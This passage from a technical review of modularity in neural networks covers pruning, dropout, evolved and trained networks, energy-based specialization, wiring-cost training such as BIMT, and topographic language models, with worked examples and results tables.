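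Their method removes as much of the network as possible without losing accuracy:

1. Train the full network, then estimate how much the loss would change if each hidden neuron's activation were zero.
2. Remove the neurons with the smallest estimated effects and retrain. Repeat until accuracy falls below that of the full network, then go back one step and try a smaller cut. Stop when not even one more neuron can go.
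3. Remove individual connections in the same way, starting with the smallest weights.
4. Within each layer, group neurons that can reach similar sets of later neurons. Merge groups in adjacent layers if most of their connections run between them.

Patil and colleagues prune neurons before connections because pruning connections alone missed some subfunctions. Pruning only connections recovered separate inputs well, but not a densely connected group whose result several outputs reuse. They suspect that the early rounds remove connections from every neuron, leaving none with enough to compute a subfunction that needs many inputs.

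They also trained networks to name two MNIST digits placed side by side, with separate outputs for each digit. In 33 of 36 trials across different network widths and depths, the method found two completely separate modules while keeping accuracy at 99% or higher. With no path between the modules, deleting one can't affect the answer for the other digit. But this is the easiest case, since the two halves of the task share neither inputs nor outputs.

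In a harder task, the network had to compute three Boolean functions from the values of two digits. The method usually found the three output modules, but it recovered the two input modules reliably only in deeper networks, and it often merged the middle layers into one module. It also succeeded less often when subfunctions had overlapping inputs or were reused by few outputs. Sometimes the method found a different structure that computes the same function, so a network that doesn't match the expected structure may still have structure.

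The procedure takes a lot of compute because it retrains the network each time it prunes and tries many pruning rates. It also relies on thresholds for grouping neurons, and Patil and colleagues used different ones for the Boolean and digit tasks. Someone studying a task with unknown structure would have less to guide their choice of thresholds.

### Evidence from transformers

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) directly tests whether pruning makes vision transformers more modular. The main experiments prune DeiT-III, a model trained on ImageNet, using Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input activation. Zhang clustered the weights of each MLP block separately and measured the modularity gap, the average n-cut of the shuffled versions minus the n-cut of the original.

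| Model | Modularity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 83.7% |
| Retrained without pruning | 0.27 | 81.6% |
| 70% pruned and retrained | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| 90% pruned and retrained | 1.03 | 61.5% |

Retraining alone leaves the gap unchanged, so pruning must cause the increase. At 70% sparsity, the gap falls from 0.54 to 0.33 when the shuffles preserve the pattern of surviving connections. Most of the added structure therefore comes from which weights Wanda removed.

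Zhang then checked whether pruning had made the model's decisions about different classes more separate. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a small set of activations that could reproduce the model's decision about that class with all other activations held at their averages. These sets contained 15.0% of the activations in the original model and 15.6 to 15.9% in the Wanda-pruned ones. The core shared by nearly all classes did not shrink relative to the size of the sets either, and at 90% sparsity it was about 11% larger. Pruning made the weights more modular, but it did not make the classes depend on smaller or more separate parts.

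The sizes of these sets depend on the search method, but other evidence suggests that the sets are not just a product of that method. After pruning without retraining, restoring the removed weights inside a class's own set undid 93% of the damage to the classes overall. Restoring as many weights from other classes' sets or from random ones undid at most 42%. Zhang suggests that pruning comes too late, because it removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organized. The different result in *Neural Sculpting* may also reflect the task, since ImageNet classes share many visual features while the two digits share none of their input.

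No comparable study of dropout, L1 or L2 in language models seems to have appeared by October 2026. Developers of large language models generally leave out dropout because their models see most of the training text only once and overfit little. The closest evidence comes from *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), in which Liu, Bauer and Manning found that models with up to 1.4 billion parameters performed better when trained without dropout. In tests on a smaller model, leaving out dropout also made facts somewhat easier to change with an editing method that adjusts the weights, but there was no difference with a method that edits activations.

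They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact. They did not measure clusterability, but their idea is compatible with the results for small image classifiers, because the separate copies could lie in weakly connected groups. If the idea is right, dropout could make a fact harder to remove cleanly even as it lowers the n-cut, because a fact deleted from one group would survive in another.

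## Which tasks and resource limits lead parts of a network to specialize?

Researchers have studied which tasks favor modules using simulated evolution, small trained networks, and models simple enough to solve on paper.

### Goals that change but share subgoals

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved networks with a standard evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that best meet a goal. They repeatedly switched between several goals, each a different combination of subgoals. The networks became modular and adapted quickly after each switch.

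Simulated evolution toward a constant goal usually produces nonmodular networks. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007), even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that raise its fitness and lower its modularity. When the goals varied, the networks had a module for each subgoal, and evolution rewired the connections between modules after each change of goal.

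Suppose a circuit has four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. Under one goal, the output should be true if a differs from b and c differs from d. Under the other, it should be true if either pair differs. A circuit with a separate module for each pair can adapt by changing "and" to "or" in its last step, while a circuit that mixes all four inputs from the start may need changes throughout. Both circuits can be equally fit if the goal never changes, but if it alternates, selection favors the modular circuit because it needs fewer mutations to recover.

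Varying goals can also rule out nonmodular solutions that a single goal would allow. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied this kind of evolution in a model with an exact solution. A linear network with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the idea. Its first output is

y₁ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂.

Suppose one goal is to return (1, 1) for the input (1, 1), and the other is to return (1, −1) for the input (1, −1). The first output is y₁ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂, so the first goal requires a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1, which weights of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy as well as 1 and 0. The second goal requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1. Only a₁₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 0 satisfy both, so y₁ can't depend on x₂. By the same reasoning, y₂ can't depend on x₁. In this example, learning both input-output pairs at once would give the same weights, so having both goals matters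 more than switching between them.

*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes an explanation for modularity that doesn't depend on goals changing. When a gene network has to produce a new pattern of activity while preserving an old one, modularity keeps the two from interfering with each other.

Alternating goals don't always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations with alternating targets in which modularity did not increase under any combination of settings. The type of mutation also matters. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals led to modular structure when mutations multiplied connection strengths by random numbers, but not when they added random numbers. A connection near zero stays there when multiplied, but addition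 keeps moving it away. Gradient descent also changes weights by addition, though its steps are not random, so ordinary training may not respond to varying goals the way evolution does.

### Two images and one answer

Filan and colleagues suspected that networks become clusterable when different parts compute different things independently. To test this, they made "halves" datasets by squeezing two images side by side into one. In the "same" version, both halves belong to the same class, and the correct answer is that class. In the "diff" version, the classes are random, and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum. For Fashion-MNIST, they added the class numbers. In the diff version, a network could use separate neurons for each half and combine the results at the end. The table gives average n-cuts for fully connected networks divided into 12 groups, along with accuracy on test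 images.

| Images | Pruned? | Same: trained / shuffled | Accuracy | Diff: trained / shuffled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 10.04 / 10.10 | 99.3% | 9.87 / 10.31 | 92.6% |
| MNIST | Yes | 8.92 / 9.04 | 99.5% | 8.46 / 9.18 | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 9.78 / 9.92 | 94.0% | 9.88 / 10.25 | 71.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 8.45 / 8.80 | 94.7% | 8.64 / 9.05 | 72.4% |

All 20 "diff" networks were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffles, compared with 13 of the 20 "same" networks. Filan and colleagues conclude that the diff task increases relative clusterability but not absolute clusterability. However, the effect on absolute clusterability differs between the datasets. The diff networks have lower n-cuts on MNIST but higher ones on Fashion-MNIST. The larger gap between the diff networks and their shuffles on Fashion-MNIST arises only because the shuffles are even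 harder to divide.

The diff task is also much harder, since it involves 100 pairs of classes and requires addition. Some of the effect may therefore come from difficulty rather than from having two separable halves. A better control would be an equally hard task that a network can't split between the two images.

Convolutional networks respond to similar patterns wherever they appear in an image, so Filan and colleagues trained them on "stack" datasets, which put the two images in separate input channels. The n-cut was lower for the diff version in all four comparisons, by 0.12 to 0.38. But only four of the 20 diff networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions, and none of those four had been pruned.

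### Two modules with a limited number of connections

Filan and colleagues chose the task and measured the resulting structure, whereas Béna and Goodman fixed the structure and measured how much its parts specialized. In the odd-or-even task described earlier, each of their two recurrent modules receives one digit and needs only the parity of the other digit.

The first version of the study, Béna and Goodman (2021), *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used modules of 100 neurons. The number of connections between modules was fixed, but their placement could change during training. Whenever a connection's strength fell to zero, the algorithm activated a different one at random, so the limited connections could move to more useful places.

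Béna and Goodman used three measures of specialization in the 2025 paper:

1. **Probing.** Freeze the trained network, then train a separate network to name one of the digits from the activity of one module.
2. **Ablation.** Train a readout to name the digits from both modules, then mask one module and see how much accuracy falls for each digit.
3. **Correlation.** Check whether a module's activity is more alike for two inputs that share a particular digit than for two inputs in general.

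Each measure gives a score M(m, k) for module m and digit k. If b is the score that indicates no relationship, the normalized score is (M − b)/(1 − b). Subtracting a module's normalized score for digit 1 from its score for digit 0 gives F⁰ for one module and F¹ for the other. The specialization of the whole network is

F = |F⁰ − F¹|/2.

Suppose probing recovers a module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 28% of the time. Since guessing is right 10% of the time, the normalized scores are 0.9 and 0.2. If the other module has the same scores with the digits swapped, F⁰ = 0.7, F¹ = −0.7 and F = 0.7. If probing recovers both digits equally well from each module, F = 0. Even the ideal solution might not reach 1, because knowing whether the other digit is odd or even leaves five possibilities, which allows a 20% success rate. If each module also recognized its own digit perfectly, F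 would be about 0.89.

The 2021 study used a similar correlation measure, but replaced ablation with weight masks like those of Csordás and colleagues. Its version of probing required a narrow layer of five neurons between each module and its output. Without that layer, a retrained readout could classify the digits very accurately even when the module's recurrent weights were random. A probe can therefore detect information that a module has merely passed along, so its accuracy needs to be compared with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained module.

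The table shows how many connections each level of structural modularity allows and what the 2021 study found at that level. The connection counts follow from the formula for Q.

| Q | Share of possible connections present | Connections each way, 25-neuron modules | Connections each way, 100-neuron modules | Specialization in the 100-neuron modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 17.6% | 110 | 1,765 | Little or none is possible |
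| 0.40 | 11.1% | 69 | 1,111 | Begins to rise substantially on the weight-mask measure |
| 0.49 | 1.0% | 6 | 101 | Begins to rise on the other two measures |

Q can't exceed 0.5 here, so specialization on two of the three measures required almost complete separation. Structural modularity therefore doesn't guarantee specialization. One likely reason is that Q depends on the fraction of possible connections that are present, while the modules' capacity to exchange information depends more on the number of connections between them. At the same Q, modules four times as large have 16 times as many connections between them.

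The 2025 paper varied the number of connections between the modules, the size of the modules and the relationship between the digits. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections mattered most, because they were the module's only source of information about the other digit. When both modules received both digits, specialization was weaker overall and depended mainly on module size. The modules specialized when they were too small for either one to recognize both digits alone. Accuracy on the main task was lower when the modules had fewer connections between them.

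Specialization fell as the two digits became more likely to match. It was stronger when the modules received letters from two separate sets, so that learning to recognize one set was less useful for the other. A shared readout and a narrow layer before the output also encouraged specialization. With separate readouts, the network used the answer of whichever module was more confident. One module often came to determine most of the answers, and it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman note that when one module determines the answer and the other provides context, this is also a kind of specialization, but their measures don't detect it.

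Specialization also changed while the network was running. With unchanging images and many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level. When the images were noisy, each time step brought new information worth sharing, and specialization kept falling. If only one digit had appeared so far, both modules began to specialize in it. Testing only at the final time step could miss a division of labor that existed earlier.

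### When saving energy separates two variables

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derive an exact condition for specialization in a simple model. A linear network has to encode several variables in its neurons' activations and recover them perfectly. Activations can't be negative, and there are more neurons than variables. Among the networks that can do this, the theory considers the one that minimizes

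average sum of squared activations + λ × sum of squared weights.

The code is modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable. To see when this saves energy, shift two variables s₁ and s₂ so that their averages are zero, and compare a mixed neuron with a pair of separate ones:

mixed: w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b

separate: w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂

Each bias must be just large enough to prevent negative activations, so b is minus the lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ in the dataset. When one averages the squared activations, the terms for how much each variable varies are the same on both sides and cancel. The separate neurons use less energy if

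b² + 2w₁w₂ × average(s₁s₂) > b₁² + b₂².

Dorrell and colleagues prove that the best code is modular exactly when an inequality of this form holds for every choice of weights, except those that already make a neuron depend on only one variable. The inequality applies after flipping the sign of any variable that extends further below zero than above it. The condition depends on how the variables correlate and on whether they reach their extremes together, but not on λ.

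The example below uses variables between −1 and 1, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 or −1. Each value of w₂ gives a different mixed neuron, and the table lists the one that uses fewer resources.

| Data points (s₁, s₂) | Correlation | Energy of mixed neuron | Energy of two separate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four corners, (±1, ±1), equally often | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| All four corners, with s₁ = s₂ 80% of the time | 0.6 | 4.8 | 4 |
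| Only (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally often | 0 | 2 | 3 |

When the data include all four corners, both variables sometimes equal −1 at once. A neuron that adds them needs a bias of 2, which contributes 4 to its energy, while two separate neurons need biases of 1 and contribute 2 in total. In the last row, the variables are uncorrelated but never equal −1 together. The mixed neuron then needs a bias of only 1, so mixing uses less energy.

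The same condition can be stated geometrically. For two uncorrelated variables that range from −1 to 1, the best code is modular if the smallest convex shape containing all the data points also contains the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The four corners form a square, which contains the circle, but the points in the last row form a diamond, which does not. If the variables are correlated, an ellipse replaces the circle.

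This is why the title distinguishes range from independence. A network can represent two strongly correlated variables separately, as long as every combination of their extreme values occurs. In tests on linear networks, removing a single data point turned a modular code into a mixed one.

Dorrell and colleagues then trained a nonlinear network to look at images with one bright pixel and report which region contained the pixel and where in that region it was. When these two variables were independent, the hidden neurons separated them if the network had ReLU neurons and penalties on activations and weights, but not without those constraints. Removing combinations of the variables' values at the corners of their range increasingly mixed the two variables in the hidden neurons, while removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that preserved the full range also caused less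 mixing than removing corners did, even when the variables shared the same amount of information. The theory's exact condition covers only the linear model, but its broad predictions held in this network.

These results suggest another explanation for the drop in specialization that Béna and Goodman found when the digits usually match. A probe can then often guess the other digit from a module that responds only to its own, so measured specialization would fall even if the modules had not started sharing work. Dorrell and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring what information a neuron carries about one variable once the others are known. Repeating the two-module experiment with such a measure would show how much of the drop comes from the digits' correlation alone.

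### When separate modules generalize better

Saving energy is one reason to separate functions, and generalizing to new combinations of familiar features is another. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of generalization in deep linear networks. These networks have several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them, so researchers can calculate how they learn.

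In one task, an agent has to reach one of eight objects. Each object has three binary properties (size, shape and color) and a separate feature that identifies its position. The agent must output a series of left and right turns, which depend only on the properties, and a memorized action unique to each object. Learning the whole task requires seeing all eight objects, but a module that maps properties to turns needs to see only three, provided that their properties are linearly independent. Three objects chosen at random are linearly independent in this sense 57% of the time, and four include such a set of three 91% of the time.

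Jarvis and colleagues report that nonmodular networks don't learn this general mapping by gradient descent, even though it is available to them. To illustrate, suppose a turn depends only on size, coded as ±1, and each object's position feature is 1 for that object and 0 for the others. The network can predict the turn by giving size a weight of a and each position feature a weight of c or −c, depending on the object's size, with a + c = 1. Training on all eight objects from very small weights finds the solution that minimizes a² + 8c², which is a = 8/9 and c = 1/9, so one ninth of the answer comes from memorized positions. If each object had eight identical position features, that share would rise to one half.

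Giving the turns their own module doesn't solve the problem if the module still receives the position features, because the same calculation applies. This fits Jarvis and colleagues' conclusion that a modular architecture generalizes fully only if it separates the simpler part of the task perfectly. Their results also held for a convolutional network that labeled handwritten numbers from 0 to 999. Building in modules is therefore of limited use to a designer who doesn't already know how the task divides.

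### What a task must offer before modules pay

Separable inputs are more likely to produce modules if the network has to process them at the same time. Filan and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of MNIST digits and images of vertical lines labeled by the number of lines. They expected the mixture to give a lower n-cut than either dataset alone if different parts of the network handled different kinds of image. Pruned networks trained without dropout averaged 7.96 on the mixture, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. Using separate classes for digits and lines gave 8.26, also in between. A network that sees one image at a time can use the same neurons for both kinds, whereas in the halves datasets both images arrive together and compete for the same neurons. This evidence is modest because the line images are artificial and networks trained on them with dropout generalized badly.

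Subgoals can encourage modules even when the inputs don't divide into separate groups. Filan and colleagues' polynomial task has only two inputs, but apart from constants, each output is a sum of terms drawn from the same set of eight. Each term appears in half of the outputs, so a network can compute it once and reuse it. Any modules should therefore correspond to terms rather than outputs. Pruned networks trained without a weight penalty had an average n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for the same networks with shuffled weights, but the n-cut can't show whether the modules correspond to terms.

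Limited capacity can lead parts of a network to specialize or to share work. Béna and Goodman's small modules specialized because neither could recognize both digits by itself. But if two subtasks need the same intermediate result, a small network benefits more from computing it once and sharing it. Shrinking a network should therefore encourage specialization only when its subtasks have little work in common. Similarly, limiting the connections between modules should help only when each module can do most of its job with its own inputs.

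## Do penalties on long connections produce modules?

In a brain, a long connection takes more material and energy than a short one. Researchers can imitate this in an artificial network by giving each neuron a position and penalizing each connection by the size of its weight times its length. Small networks trained this way often develop groups of neurons that are visible in a drawing of the weights. It is less certain that the groups do separate jobs, and few researchers have tested this by removing a group.

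### Charging for wire

With a cost on wire, the training loss becomes

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum over all connections of |weight| × length).

If every connection had the same length, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. With unequal lengths, the penalty pulls each weight toward zero with a strength of λ times the connection's length, so a long connection keeps a nonzero weight only if it lowers the prediction loss enough to offset its penalty.

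The cost also depends on where the neurons are. Take the paired network from the n-cut example, where the connections x₁–h₁ and x₂–h₂ have weight 0.9 and the other two have weight 0.1. Put x₁ at position 0 in the first row and x₂ at position 1. In the second row, put h₁ at 1 and h₂ at 0, so that the strong connections cross. Let the length of a connection be its horizontal distance plus 0.5 for the gap between rows. The strong connections then have length 1.5 and the weak ones 0.5, so the cost is

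2 × 0.9 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.8.

Now swap h₁ and h₂, along with all their weights. The strong connections become the short ones, and the cost falls to

2 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.2.

The network still computes the same function. If its output neuron is midway between the two positions, the penalty on the outgoing connections doesn't change either.

The n-cut of these four neurons is 0.2 both before and after the swap, because no connection has changed. The swap makes the two pairs easier to see but no more separate. But before the swap, the penalty pulls three times as hard on the strong connections as on the weak ones, and afterward the ratio is reversed. Further training can then remove the connections between the pairs, which would lower the n-cut.

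Gradient descent cannot easily make this swap by itself. It would have to gradually remove each hidden neuron from one position and rebuild it in the other, and the prediction loss would probably rise during the process.

### From brain development to evolved networks

The idea that reducing wiring might produce modules as a side effect is old. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) trace it to the 1899 writings of Santiago Ramón y Cajal, one of the founders of neuroscience.

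In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) studied the effect of penalizing long connections in simulated networks. They wanted to explain how the adult brain's modular organization could arise during development, since some evidence suggested that newborns' brains are not modular in the same way. Their networks became more modular when they minimized connection length as well as error. According to Clune and colleagues, a later study with other learning algorithms failed to replicate this, which raised doubts about how general the result was.

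Clune and colleagues used simulated evolution instead of learning. Their networks had at most 14 hidden neurons and received an eight-pixel image, called a retina. Certain patterns counted as an object on the left half of the image, and slightly different ones counted on the right half. The network had to detect whether both halves contained an object.

In one version of the experiment, selection favored only accuracy on the 256 possible images. In the other, it also favored a smaller sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Selection used this sum only 25% of the time, so accuracy mattered more. Each version ran 50 times, for 25,000 generations per run.

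| Result | Selection for accuracy alone | Selection for accuracy and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one neuron that solves the left half perfectly and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |

The penalty improved accuracy, perhaps because networks with fewer connections have fewer parameters to tune. In a separate search, Clune and colleagues found networks with perfect accuracy across a wide range of modularity and penalty values, so selecting for accuracy alone does little to favor modular networks. The perfect networks with the lowest penalties, however, were modular.

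Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. The results also held when the researchers put the input pixels in random order, so that the left and right halves were no longer spatially separate (Q was then 0.35). In networks this small, a limit on the number of connections seems to be enough to produce modules. But the limit has to come from selection, because making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one produced neither sparser nor more modular networks.

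The penalty also raised Q, though by less, on a task with no separable halves, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were black. A high Q therefore doesn't show that the modules correspond to parts of the task.

Networks evolved with the wiring penalty adapted faster when the goal changed. After a switch from "both halves contain an object" to "at least one half does", they needed a median of 3 generations to perform perfectly again, compared with 65 for networks evolved without the penalty. After the opposite switch, they needed 12, compared with 222.5. Combining the penalty with alternating goals gave higher modularity than either alone.

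### Brain-inspired modular training

Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to gradient descent, in a method they call brain-inspired modular training, or BIMT. It works as follows:

1. **Embed the network in space.** Put each layer in a row and space its neurons evenly. For images, use a flat sheet for each layer, so that the pixels keep their arrangement.
2. **Add the wiring cost to the loss.** Each weight pays for its size times its length. Each bias pays for its size times the gap between layers.
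3. **Swap neurons.** Every 200 training steps, rank the neurons in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. For each of the top k, find the neuron in the same layer whose exchange with it would lower the wiring cost most, and swap them if the cost falls.

In many of the experiments, λ was ten times as large in the middle of training as at the beginning and end. This let the network learn the task, then lose connections, and then recover some accuracy.

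Liu and colleagues compared the parts of the method on a small problem with two outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. An L1 penalty alone gave a fairly sparse network without visible modules. The full method gave two parallel modules, and its test loss was lower than with L1 but slightly higher than with ordinary training. After they pruned the networks, length-weighted L1 without swaps did as well as the full method, and both did better than plain L1. So the length weighting seems to account for the gain in sparsity, while the swaps mostly make the layout neater.

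For several formulas, the diagram of the trained network matched the formula's structure. A network trained to output x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which share no inputs, split into two parallel parts. Another network, trained to output the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), had a layer with a single active neuron, whose activation closely tracked the quantity under the square root.

The table shows what the method cost on these and other tasks.

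| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formulas with separate inputs | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance formula | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Linear regression from an example in the input (transformer) | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations of four objects | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
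| MNIST digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest or absent. That is fair for the three tasks measured by accuracy, although the method makes a third more errors on MNIST. On two of the formulas, the loss rose by factors of about 8 and 11. It was still small in absolute terms, but a scientist who needs precise predictions might not accept the increase.

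The MNIST network became sparse and stopped using the uninformative outer pixels. Its outputs for 1 and 7 moved next to each other, probably because the digits look alike. But the network did not form a separate module for each digit, and there is no obvious reason it should, since the digits share strokes.

The drawings can also make groups within a network look more separate than they are. They include every weight, but line thickness is proportional to weight, so the smallest connections are invisible. Many tiny connections between two groups could still have some effect together. Testing this would require deleting those connections or one of the groups.

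### Recurrent networks with neurons in space

*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a recurrent network that learned 20 simple tasks modeled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share a set of subtasks, so the network could benefit from building a group of neurons for each subtask and reusing it. The 400 hidden neurons were arranged on a 20 × 20 grid. Training applied an L1 penalty to all weights and an extra penalty for length to connections between hidden neurons.

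After training, about 100 neurons did most of the work. The researchers measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each task, and grouped neurons with similar profiles. They then checked whether the groups were also compact on the grid, using two measures:

- the share of neurons with no member of their own group among their eight neighbors
- the average spread of a group across the grid.

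They compared both numbers with those from 10,000 copies of the network with the positions of the important neurons shuffled. The groups in the BIMT network were far more compact than those in the shuffled copies. Networks trained with plain L1 or no regularizer were similar to their shuffled copies.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because neither plain L1 nor ordinary training takes position into account, so those networks could hardly have differed from their shuffles. They might contain groups that are just as separate but whose members are scattered over the grid. A measure that ignores position, such as the n-cut or Q of the hidden weights, would be a better way to compare the three kinds of training.

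Accuracy fell only slightly. On the grid, BIMT gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than plain L1. On a harder set of 84 tasks, with the neurons arranged in a line, the two methods gave about the same trade-off. Some fairly strong long connections also remained, which probably link the groups.

*Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (Achterberg et al., 2023) found a similar result in three dimensions, using networks trained on simple inference tasks under limits on space and communication. The networks became modular, with mostly local connections and a few shortcuts, and neurons with similar functions clustered together. But the networks also used a mixed-selective code, in which single neurons respond to several task variables, so deleting one structural module could harm several functions.

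### Does the layout make circuits easier to find?

Liu and colleagues hoped that visible modules would help other methods of studying networks. Nainani (2024) tested this on MNIST in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. He trained five networks, each with a different method, and searched each one for a circuit that detects circles and another that detects straight lines.

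For circles, the search used pairs of digits such as 3 and 8. It ran the network on the 3, replaced one neuron's activation with its value for the 8, and recorded how far this moved the output toward the one for the 8. The neurons that moved it furthest formed the circuit. The table shows how much each circuit's output scores differed from the full network's, with 95% confidence intervals, where smaller differences are better.

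| Training | Circles | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 |
| L1 weighted by length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 |
| BIMT (weighted by length, with swaps) | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 |

Most of the improvement comes from plain L1. BIMT is clearly better than L1 for circles, but for lines the difference is much smaller than the margin of error. The intervals come from resampling the images, so they leave out the variation between training runs. Swaps should make little difference under a plain L1 penalty, which ignores position, so the gaps of 0.3 to 0.4 between the second and third rows give a rough idea of that variation.

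Nainani also concludes that BIMT speeds up the search, but it was only slightly faster than L1, taking 93.8 seconds instead of 94.3 for circles and 84.5 instead of 86.1 for lines. The BIMT circuits were sparser, leaving out 98.6% of connections for circles compared with 95.5% for L1. The methods with swaps took much longer to train and needed almost 1.5 times as much memory during training. This may be a problem for large models, although one could swap less often.

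### Topographic language models

Most work on larger networks has instead used topographic models, which reward similarity between neighboring units, usually without penalizing long connections. These models reproduce the brain's topography, the tendency of neighboring neurons to respond to similar things.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a language model about the size of GPT-2 small on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They placed the 784 outputs of each attention layer and each MLP layer on a 28 × 28 grid and added a spatial loss for every layer:

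spatial loss = ½ × (1 − corr(r, d)).

Here r lists the correlation between the activations of each pair of units, d lists the inverse of the distance between them, and corr is the correlation between the two lists. The loss is zero when the correlation between units' activations rises linearly with inverse distance. To save computation, the researchers applied the loss to five small neighborhoods at a time.

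To measure clustering, the researchers compared each unit's response to verbs with its response to nouns and computed Moran's I, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neighbors have similar values. TopoLM scored 0.48, and the same model without the spatial loss scored 0.11. Human brain scans scored 0.96, but a scanner averages over many neurons. When the researchers imitated this by blurring the activations, TopoLM rose to 0.81 and the ordinary model to 0.60, which means much of the apparent clustering in a blurred map comes from the blur.

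TopoLM predicted text slightly worse, with a loss of 3.075 compared with 2.966. It scored lower on BLiMP, a test of grammar (0.71 compared with 0.76), but higher on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (0.68 compared with 0.65). Rathi and colleagues suggest that the spatial loss may have reduced overfitting on GLUE.

In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) applied their loss to the weights instead of the activations. They arranged a layer's neurons on a grid, blurred the weights across it, and rewarded similarity between the original and blurred weights, which pushes neighboring neurons toward similar incoming weights. They used the loss in vision networks and in two kinds of language model with 125 million parameters. On BLiMP, one kind of language model had scores comparable to the ordinary model's, and the other's scores were close. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, the drop in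 performance depended heavily on the strength of the loss. It was about 3% in a version designed for comparison with an earlier topographic model, which had a 6% drop, and 25% at the strongest setting.

A third design, *Topoformer* (2025), comes closer to a limit on wiring because it allows only local connections in part of the attention mechanism. Its developers scaled it up to a BERT model, an older kind of transformer that fills in missing words, and reported no significant loss in task performance.

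These models show that small language models can be made topographic without losing much performance, but topography is weaker evidence of modules than short wiring is. The losses of TopoLM and TopoNets don't penalize connections between distant regions, so a unit can receive input from anywhere in the previous layer. Rathi and colleagues gave each layer its own random arrangement of units, because otherwise the model satisfied the spatial loss by copying the same pattern from layer to layer. A cluster in one layer therefore has no natural continuation in the next, and the clusters don't form separate paths through the network.

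Researchers can also create a topographic map without changing the network. Deb and colleagues describe earlier methods that rearrange the units of a trained model so that similar units become neighbors. Rearranging the units changes neither the representations nor the effect of ablating any given set of units, so a topographic map alone isn't evidence that one function can be removed without harming another.

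In TopoLM, several spatially separate clusters responded more to sentences than to strings of nonwords, but most of these clusters had similar response profiles and seemed to do much the same thing. Rathi and colleagues, who built TopoLM, also examined an earlier version of Topoformer. They found smooth maps for nouns and verbs, with a Moran's I of 0.66, but only about 11% of the units responded significantly differently to the two.

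Ablation may also be harder to interpret when neighboring neurons are similar. Deb and colleagues shrank the grids in a language model by 80%, which cut its total size from 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters. The most topographic models kept most of their performance, so their neighboring neurons must carry much of the same information. Ablating a small patch might therefore have little effect.

### What happened when researchers removed the clusters

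Neither of these studies of language models shows what a cluster is needed for. Rathi and colleagues measured what each unit responds to. Deb and colleagues' "lesioning" removed the smallest weights throughout the network, not the neurons in a cluster. *Growing Brains* also identifies its groups from activity alone.

Liu and colleagues removed whole modules from their network for addition modulo 59, and removing any one of the three made most of the answers wrong. When they retrained from other random starting weights, the number of modules varied but was usually odd, which fits their explanation that the modules vote. The penalty on long connections produced clear structural modules that all worked on the same task.

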